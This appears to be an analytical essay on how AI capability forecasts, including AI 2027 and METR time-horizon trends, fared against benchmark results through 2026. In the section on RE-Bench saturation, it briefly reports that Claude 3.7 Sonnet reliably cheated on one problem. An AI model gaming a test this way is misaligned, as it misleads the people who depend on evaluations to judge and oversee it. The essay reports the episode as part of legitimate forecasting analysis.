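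Much of this arises because the time needed to reach a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress. Slower progress than expected therefore lengthens the wait by more than equally faster progress shortens it. If ratings have to rise by 100 points and the best guess is 10 points a month, the expected wait is ten months. At 15 points a month, it falls to just under seven months, but at 5 points a month, it doubles to 20. The early side is also limited because no agent had reached any of the thresholds by February 2025. RE-Bench had the fewest results to fit, so its speed was the least certain and its late tail was the longest.

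Resampling can only reproduce the variation in the data, and the data came almost entirely from models that had improved through larger training runs. By early 2025 companies were also training reasoning models such as o1, which use more computation while working on a task (test-time computation). The high-elicitation data included one result that used o1. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts left out this change, and some of them thought the forecasts were too conservative as a result. The omission therefore made arrival earlier than forecast more likely, but the intervals extended further toward later dates than toward earlier ones.

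Chatbot Arena ratings may also miss skills that agents need. Voters judge answers in a conversation, but an agent also has to notice its mistakes and keep working for hours. If companies train a model specifically for that, its score on an agent suite could rise a great deal without much change in its rating. The S-curve from rating to score would then shift, and a forecast based on the old curve would be too low.

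### SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of a public forecasting survey, gives the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 as 80.9 per cent. That was below the high forecast of 87 per cent and well above the low forecast of 54 per cent.

Results from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggest that elaborate scaffolds had become less important. In its listed tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 73 per cent of the tasks, 19 points above the low forecast and only 8 below the best published score. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between low and high elicitation. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's scaffold differs from the one behind the low forecast and the best published score belongs to another model.

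Soon afterwards the benchmark lost much of its value as a test. It was already a repaired version of the original SWE-bench, made in 2024 when engineers reviewed 1,699 of its problems and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

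The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions don't name, so an agent fails if it fixes the bug but calls its function something else. Other tests check for behaviour that the instructions don't mention. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

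OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they remembered about the problems. All three reproduced the original fix or the problem's exact wording in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to do this. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on release notes for a later version of the software.

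These flaws make the 90 per cent forecast hard to score. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems are defective, which leaves 418 sound ones, or 83.6 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, an agent would have to pass at least 32 defective problems by guessing or remembering what the tests required. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that bad problems were holding scores down to about 80 per cent. Its reasons were that other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent, and that models had between them solved 87 per cent of the problems. The audit is better evidence about the defects, because so many engineers examined each problem. The 87 per cent figure doesn't contradict the audit if models solved some of those problems from memory.

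The best published score was 80.9 per cent in late February 2026, a few weeks before the central date. The highest score in Epoch AI's listing is 83 per cent. Companies may have achieved higher scores with their own models, and the forecast's interval runs until September 2027. Still, a score of 90 per cent would now reflect what was in the training data as much as skill at software engineering.

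### Cybench

The forecast for Cybench was too low. According to Epoch AI, the best agent at the end of 2025 solved 82 per cent of the puzzles without hints, compared with forecasts of 55 per cent with low elicitation and 66 per cent with high elicitation. An S-curve through the two high-elicitation forecasts, 66 per cent in January 2026 and 90 per cent in December 2026, reaches 82 per cent in about July 2026, so agents were roughly six months ahead of that curve.

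That left eight points, or about three of the 40 puzzles, to gain in the year before the forecast's central date for reaching 90 per cent. That date now looks more likely to have been too late than too early. However, the puzzles come from past competitions, and players often publish their solutions. OpenAI's audit did not cover Cybench, but models could have learned some of its answers in the same way.

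### People against agents on RE-Bench

Pimpale and colleagues forecast human-level performance on RE-Bench, a suite of seven research-engineering problems published with an unusually careful comparison between agents and people. In November 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR reported 71 eight-hour attempts at the problems by 61 experts. Besides the tasks described earlier, the problems included fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 and writing a scaffold to help a model solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

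METR set the starting code at 0 and a strong solution prepared by an expert at 1 so that it could combine such different problems into one score. The experts improved on the starting code in 82 per cent of attempts but matched or beat the prepared solution in only 24 per cent, so a score of 1 is well above what a typical expert achieved in a working day.

With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Both groups could split a long time allowance into separate attempts and keep the best one, so the experts' 32-hour result came from several eight-hour attempts by different people.

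An agent writes code much faster than a person, which helps most when time is short. People spend the first hours understanding the problem, but then make better use of additional time than agents do. The agents of 2024 got more from starting again many times than from continuing one long attempt. Whether agents had reached human level in 2024 therefore depended on how many hours the task allowed.

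### The later RE-Bench scores

The best agent scored about 0.6 at the end of 2024, and the forecast for January 2026 was 0.73. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 1.13 according to Epoch AI, or 1.04 according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Both scores are above 1, and they came 13 months before the forecast's central date. Human forecasters did better than the statistical method, with a median answer of 1.1 in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed.

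Google's test was more generous than the low elicitation that the forecast assumed. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the agent had 16 two-hour attempts at each problem, or 32 hours in total. On most problems, Google counted only the best attempt. On the scaling-law problem, which is about model size and length of training, it used the average because the agent can't see its score and so can't pick its best attempt. Google also left out the GPT-2 and Rust problems because they need internet access.

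An agent that averages 1.04 on five problems needs an average of 0.9 on the two missing problems to reach 1 on the whole suite. One that averages 1.13 needs about 0.68. Neither result is certain, so Gemini 3 Pro may or may not have matched the baseline on RE-Bench as a whole.

The case was stronger by February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on Google's version of the test. An agent at that level needs only about 0.33 on each missing problem. Google DeepMind reports that, on the problem of speeding up a training script, the model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the expert solution's 94 seconds. The model used Deep Think mode, which uses extra computation for reasoning, so this result relied on the kind of progress that Pimpale and colleagues had warned their forecast left out.

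February 2026 is ten months before the forecast's central date of December 2026 but well inside its interval, which began in August 2025 and spanned nearly eight years. An interval that wide was likely to contain the actual date, and anyone who planned around December 2026 would have been late. We can't tell from the scores how much of the ten-month difference came from better models and how much from allowing 16 attempts at each problem.

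### What a score of 1 establishes

An agent that scores 1 can, on average, match a strong expert solution to a well-defined research-engineering problem when a program can grade the result. Because the score is an average, it can hide large differences between problems. An agent that scored 2 on two problems and 0.4 on the other three would also average 1.04. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the scaling-law and training-script problems, but about the same on the other three.

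The baseline also stays fixed when the agent gets more time. People with 32 hours per problem did much better in 2024 than people with eight, so an agent that needs 32 hours to reach a score of 1 hasn't necessarily matched people given the same time. But 16 two-hour attempts can run in parallel, and a company may care more about the cost of a good solution than about how many attempts it took.

Google uses RE-Bench to warn of a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. It doesn't treat a score of 1 as a sign that AI can take over research, and even 1.27 was below its alert threshold. In its report, Google calls the tasks a narrow subset of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI says the problems are also unusually clean, with quick feedback and little work to do in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

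Epoch AI estimates the best possible average score at 1.82, so there was still room for improvement in February. One of the two methods in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) starts from the point when agents saturate RE-Bench, then adds the time they would need to get from there to real work at a leading AI company.

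## The AI 2027 forecast of a superhuman coder

AI 2027, published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which a leading company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence within a year. The forecast behind it uses both measures discussed so far, METR's time horizons and RE-Bench scores. Two of the scenario's contributors, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, made the forecast with professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

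AI 2027 counts an AI system as a superhuman coder if a company can use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would have 6,000 agents, each doing in 16 minutes what its best engineer does in an eight-hour day. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run. The forecast assumes that no war, pandemic, supply shortage or deliberate slowdown interferes with AI development.

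### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumes a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month trend and faster recent ones.

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time, partly because METR's contractors had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the best engineers set the baseline. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its contractors are slower than a company's own staff, so he raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

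They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to steady doubling, 45 per cent to doublings that get faster and 10 per cent to doublings that get slower. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 and the one after that 3.6. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take:

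*T* · (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

The table uses this formula with *T* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, counting from March 2025 and leaving out the rest of the model.

| | Jurkovic's threshold (240 hours) | Lifland's threshold (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months (late 2028) | 73 months (spring 2031) |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months (August 2027) | 37 months (spring 2028) |

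If each doubling takes less time than the last, Lifland's date comes three years earlier. The choice of threshold also matters much less, because the last doublings are so short (the sixteenth takes four weeks). The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic then shifts the date by about eight months, compared with more than two years under steady doubling.

The full model then makes three adjustments. It adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI in-house than they have released. The largest adjustment is for AI speeding up its own development. In Lifland's version, work on algorithms starts at 1.1 times its speed without AI and reaches 8.5 times that speed once the superhuman coder exists, which roughly halves the wait. AI Futures Project later calculated that, with every parameter at Lifland's median, the model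 gives January 2027 if doubling times shrink and September 2028 if they don't.

The forecasters ran the model thousands of times with randomly drawn parameters to get a range of dates. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

### Adding up the gaps

The other method starts from the date when agents saturate RE-Bench. The forecasters defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on five of the seven problems, which they judged to be about what the best human expert could achieve in eight hours per problem. They dropped one problem because an agent could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. An S-curve fitted to past scores suggested saturation in 2026. Jurkovic's 80% interval for the saturation date ended in November 2026, and Lifland's ended in January 2031. Gemini 3.1 Pro's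 average in February 2026, on a slightly different set of five problems, was 1.27, still below the 1.5 threshold.

An agent that saturates RE-Bench would still lack much of what a company's engineers can do. The forecasters listed the missing abilities in order and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each would take. These are their median estimates:

| What the agent must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
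|---|---|---|---|
| Finish month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Master the company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become 30 times as fast and as cheap | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
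| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The forecasters disagree most about working without tests. The FutureSearch forecasters thought that an AI without clear feedback would have to weigh the vague and changing wishes of dozens of people in the organisation. They also noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, but expected agents at this later stage to manage about as well as people in that respect. Lifland expected that an AI able to finish huge coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He got his interval of 0.8 to 45 months by multiplying several guesses. The models' weaker results on the open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026 suggest that this gap is real, but don't show how many months it adds to the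 forecast.

After allowing for AI's effect on its own development, Lifland's median with this method was December 2028, Jurkovic's was in 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. Lifland trusted this method more than the time-horizon method because it makes the gaps explicit, whereas the time-horizon method includes them all in one very uncertain threshold. But nearly every number in the table is a judgment about systems that didn't exist yet, and adding rows doesn't make those judgments better informed.

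The forecasters then allowed for factors that neither model included, such as geopolitics and the economy. Their final medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### The most likely year and the median

None of those final medians is 2027. The scenario's year was close to the mode, the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and it falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. If someone gives a 20 per cent chance to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent to 2029 and spreads the rest thinly over later decades, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is after 2029. There is also an 80 per cent chance that a superhuman coder does not arrive in 2027. In Lifland's version of the gaps method, the mode was 2027, the median was December 2028 and the 80% interval extended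 past 2050.

The choice of 2027 also partly reflects how long the writing took. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the dates matched the median forecast of the lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team started. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticises several newspapers for comparing the old mode with a new median, which made the change of view look larger than it was. The authors accept some of the blame because they had not displayed their original medians prominently. Someone who read only the scenario could easily have taken March 2027 for the date they expected.

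### The critique of the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecast and its computer code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The critique mainly targeted the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon and whatever threshold the forecaster chooses. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026.

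The forecasters had also fixed the 10 per cent figure without any uncertainty, although nobody had measured it and the forecast is sensitive to it. With Lifland's threshold and no other adjustments, the wait is 37 months if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, 51 months if it takes 5 per cent less, and 28 months if it takes 15 per cent less.

AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It argued that the nanosecond test changes the AI's starting horizon but wrongly leaves its initial doubling time the same. It said doublings get easier because the AI has become more capable, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time. This is a good answer to the test, but it gives no reason to prefer 10 per cent to 5.

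They gave two arguments for the curve itself. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must bend upwards before then. METR had made the same point in its 2025 paper. The second is that very short tasks depend on scattered bits of specialised knowledge, whereas long projects depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long project to another, so doubling the time horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less progress than doubling it from one minute to two.

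Both arguments support an upward bend at some point, but neither shows that it had begun at horizons of 15 minutes. Lifland intuitively expected the bend to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he compared the difficulty of different doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the model, he got a reduction of about 7 per cent per doubling between hours and weeks and about 30 per cent between weeks and years. By those estimates, the model's curve was too steep at the short horizons where it started. The authors still concluded that they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45 per cent. They relied on these arguments because they agreed that the recent data were weak evidence either way.

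### Data, code and corrections

titotal showed how little the data could settle. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 models almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other reached only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The authors liked this part of the critique and said so.

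Two of the six curves have since proved too fast. The steepest curve and the one that used AI 2027's shrinking doubling times with Jurkovic's median parameters both reached his threshold of a month and a half in mid-2026, but in November 2026 the best public models could finish tasks of only about a week.

Other criticisms concerned the code. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed those dates, but they largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and later dropped it. A widely shared graph of rising time horizons had not come from the model either. The forecasters eventually found a mistake in the graph that made the horizon grow too quickly in 2025, and they apologised.

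titotal's most consequential discovery came from running the model backwards. It implied that AI assistance in 2022 had made research slower than no AI at all. The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the speed-up between the present (1.1 times) and the superhuman coder (8.5 times). Halfway between them, the code gave the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the added speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a total of 1.87. Correcting the bug moved the median nine months later.

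The changes and earlier corrections, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

The two sides still disagreed about how to use such a model. titotal thought that people should not base important decisions on it and should prefer plans that work under great uncertainty. The forecasters agreed about the plans but argued that nobody can avoid relying on some forecast. A student who starts law school, for instance, is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, even if she never estimates the probability. The corrections partly support both sides. A median that moves 27 months when people check the code is no basis for planning around a particular year, but even the corrected 30 per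 cent would have been a serious reason to prepare for an early arrival.

### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 also made many predictions for 2025. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated how fast each predicted quantity had moved compared with the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent, based on newer data.

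AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Defective problems that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may explain some of the shortfall. The scenario's forecast for OSWorld, the suite of desktop tasks, was also too high.

Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, although its valuation passed $500 billion four months late. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model among those that reached a superhuman coder on the scenario's schedule, so on this measure AI was on time. Compared with the mistaken public graph, it grew only 0.66 times as fast as expected, so someone who trusted the graph would have concluded that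 AI was well behind schedule.

Any single percentage for the pace of progress relative to the AI 2027 forecast depends on which predictions are included and how they are averaged. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the February figure rose from 65 per cent to 75. In August 2026 they put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, but by then they had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from that removal.

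The authors also use the pace to make a forecast. At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, the events it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027. This calculation assumes that progress will stay slower than the scenario by the same proportion as in the first year, although in the scenario progress speeds up sharply once AI does more of the research.

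### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Model replaced both methods. It still extended METR's trend, but as a function of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional computing power. Growth in horizons could then slow if companies ran short of chips or researchers, and speed up if AI did more of the work. The model also replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder as the main milestone.

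With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old time-horizon method with shrinking doubling times. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI assistance speeds up research. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, algorithms would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, but new ideas get harder to find. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, the need for computing power to run experiments added another, and revised parameters, mostly for the time horizon, accounted for the rest. Most of the delay therefore came from better modelling, and much less from disappointing results in 2025.

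The date remained very sensitive to the shape of the horizon curve. When Kokotajlo replaced faster-than-exponential growth with steady doubling and kept his other parameters, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Steady doubling every four months gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and calculates that changing only the one that controls how doublings speed up could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. A simpler model is easier to check, but leaving out how growth will change doesn't remove the uncertainty about it.

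Adjusted for factors outside the model, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both dates earlier again, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount.

### From horizons to uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two reasons. First, nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, forecasters disagree so much about the shape of the curve that the same data can support very different dates. Kokotajlo had also worried in December 2025 that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027 because of the cost of building and timing ever-longer tasks.

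Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the number of times faster a company's software engineers work because they have AI. The simple version assumes that the added speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is *u*₀ today and the added speed doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is:

*u* = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) · 2^(*t* / *D*)

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the added speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the added speed must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

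The choice of threshold matters less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. But present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study published in February 2026 found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, gave answers that averaged 4. Keeping Kokotajlo's other numbers, the formula gives these dates:

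| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

Forecasting from uplift instead of horizons therefore replaces a dispute about the threshold with one about the starting point. This is an improvement because better studies could measure today's uplift, whereas no study can yet show what horizon would let a company do without its programmers. The doubling time is also uncertain. Taken at face value, the staff surveys imply that the added speed doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far ahead of the company's trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought growth was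 slower.

The third anchor is the leading AI company's revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relates it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress at the current rate. The authors expected growth to slow, so they used a rate of five- to sevenfold a year. They also had to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to the models' ability, such as the company devoting more computing power to customers.

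Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters each time and all three anchors feed into the same model of AI research. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

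Their August forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down:

| Arrival of an Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The AI 2027 team revised its forecasts again in November 2026, a change best considered alongside METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In August, though, even Kokotajlo gave only about a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by the start of 2027. The superhuman coder that the scenario placed in March 2027 is an even harder milestone.

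## Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 and the record of other forecasters

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. By 5 March she thought the forecast was much too low.

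### The percentiles as doubling times

METR had added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, so the forecast covered about a year of growth. If the horizon goes from 5 hours to *h* hours in 12 months, the doubling time in months is:

*D* = 12 / log₂(*h* / 5)

Her median forecast implies one doubling every 5.3 months. Her 20th percentile implies one every 7.6 months, a little slower than METR's original seven-month trend, and her 80th percentile implies one every 4 months.

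Cotra began with the long-run trend, in which horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. At that rate, 5 hours would grow to somewhat under 20 in a year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently, though it was hard to tell. Two weeks later, METR (2026) published a doubling time of 131 days, which would turn 5 hours into about 34 in a year, near the top of her range. Her median was almost exactly halfway between these two results on a logarithmic scale.

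### The revision in March

Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, so one more doubling would bring the record to 24 hours, with most of the year left. Cotra now guessed that by the end of 2026 agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite, if anyone could measure it. Her January forecast had implied about a 1 per cent chance of 100 hours or more, assuming its upper half followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

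Cotra had evidence besides the 12-hour estimate. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, and had moved a large game to a new platform. Each project would take a person weeks or months, but the agents had unusually precise instructions.

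The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and how wrong the January forecast looks depends a good deal on where in that range the model's true horizon was. The table starts from several possible horizons in early February. The 7.2-hour figure is METR's own estimate without the public tasks.

| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doubling time needed to reach 24 hours by 31 December | Horizon on 31 December if it doubles every 3.6 months |
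|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 months | 42 hours |
| 7.2 hours | 6.2 months | 57 hours |
| 12 hours | 10.8 months | 96 hours |
| 66 hours | Already passed | Over 500 hours |

At 5.3 hours, there would have been no reason to revise the January median, because reaching it still required slightly faster growth than Cotra had assumed. At 7.2 hours, reaching it required growth at roughly the long-run pace, and a forecaster who believed in the faster trend would have called the median low. The median was clearly wrong only at 12 hours or more.

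There were reasons to suspect that Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon was below 12 hours. To show how much failures on easy tasks lengthen the measured horizon, an analyst at METR recalculated it as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better than the real one.

Errors in METR's estimates of task length also inflate the horizons. About 80 per cent of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those that METR has overestimated. To estimate the effect, the analyst added more random error to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The result suggested cutting the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

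Cotra also argued that longer tasks are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, since each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to split up, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller ones. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage projects of any length by handing out pieces to the others. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But it could work for many software projects. A METR colleague had proposed measuring a task by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. A team might need only a few weeks to do a year of one person's work, so time horizons measured in one person's working time could start to rise much faster.

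Faisal reported that by late November the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. Forty hours was Cotra's 80th percentile in January, and another six weeks at the same pace would bring the figure to about 52. A result at or a little above the 80th percentile should occur about one time in five, so the January forecast was low but respectable. Her March guess looks worse, because forty hours is at least 1.3 doublings below it and only 0.7 above her January median. The comparison is loose, but she seems to have been right that her median was too low and then to have raised it too far, based on one very uncertain measurement.

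### Greenblatt's update in August 2025

A few months before Cotra's forecast, by contrast, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) why he now expected slower progress. At the start of 2025 he had taken seriously a fast scenario in which companies scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and agents reached a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

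Greenblatt found that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But a single jump with OpenAI's o3 in April, followed by ordinary growth, could explain the difference. He expected a doubling every 170 days for the next two years, which would give a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25 per cent to 15. He thought that even an agent that succeeded on 80 per cent of month-long tasks would probably need well over another year of progress before it could replace research engineers.

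On METR's larger task suite of January 2026, GPT-5's horizon was about 3.5 hours. If the horizon had then doubled every 170 days, it would have reached about 24 hours by 20 November 2026. It actually reached about 40 hours, which implies a doubling every 134 days. Greenblatt had measured that pace in 2025 and expected it to slow. He was right to drop the fast case, but he expected growth to fall back toward its average rate more than it did.

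### Expert panels and superforecasters

Cotra and Greenblatt follow AI for a living. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has put similar questions to larger groups that include experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions on politics and world events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's longest record goes back to a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of these questions were about AI achievements. Three concerned scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth concerned a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. On average, the tournament's experts had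 given these four outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent, and its superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the Olympiad gold alone, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 per cent.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. So a general tendency to underestimate technology does not explain their error on AI. Across all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

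The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in November and December 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader of the results pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, so one lucky solution would add nearly seven points. But one lucky solution can't account for a gain that the median expert had expected to take until the end of 2030.

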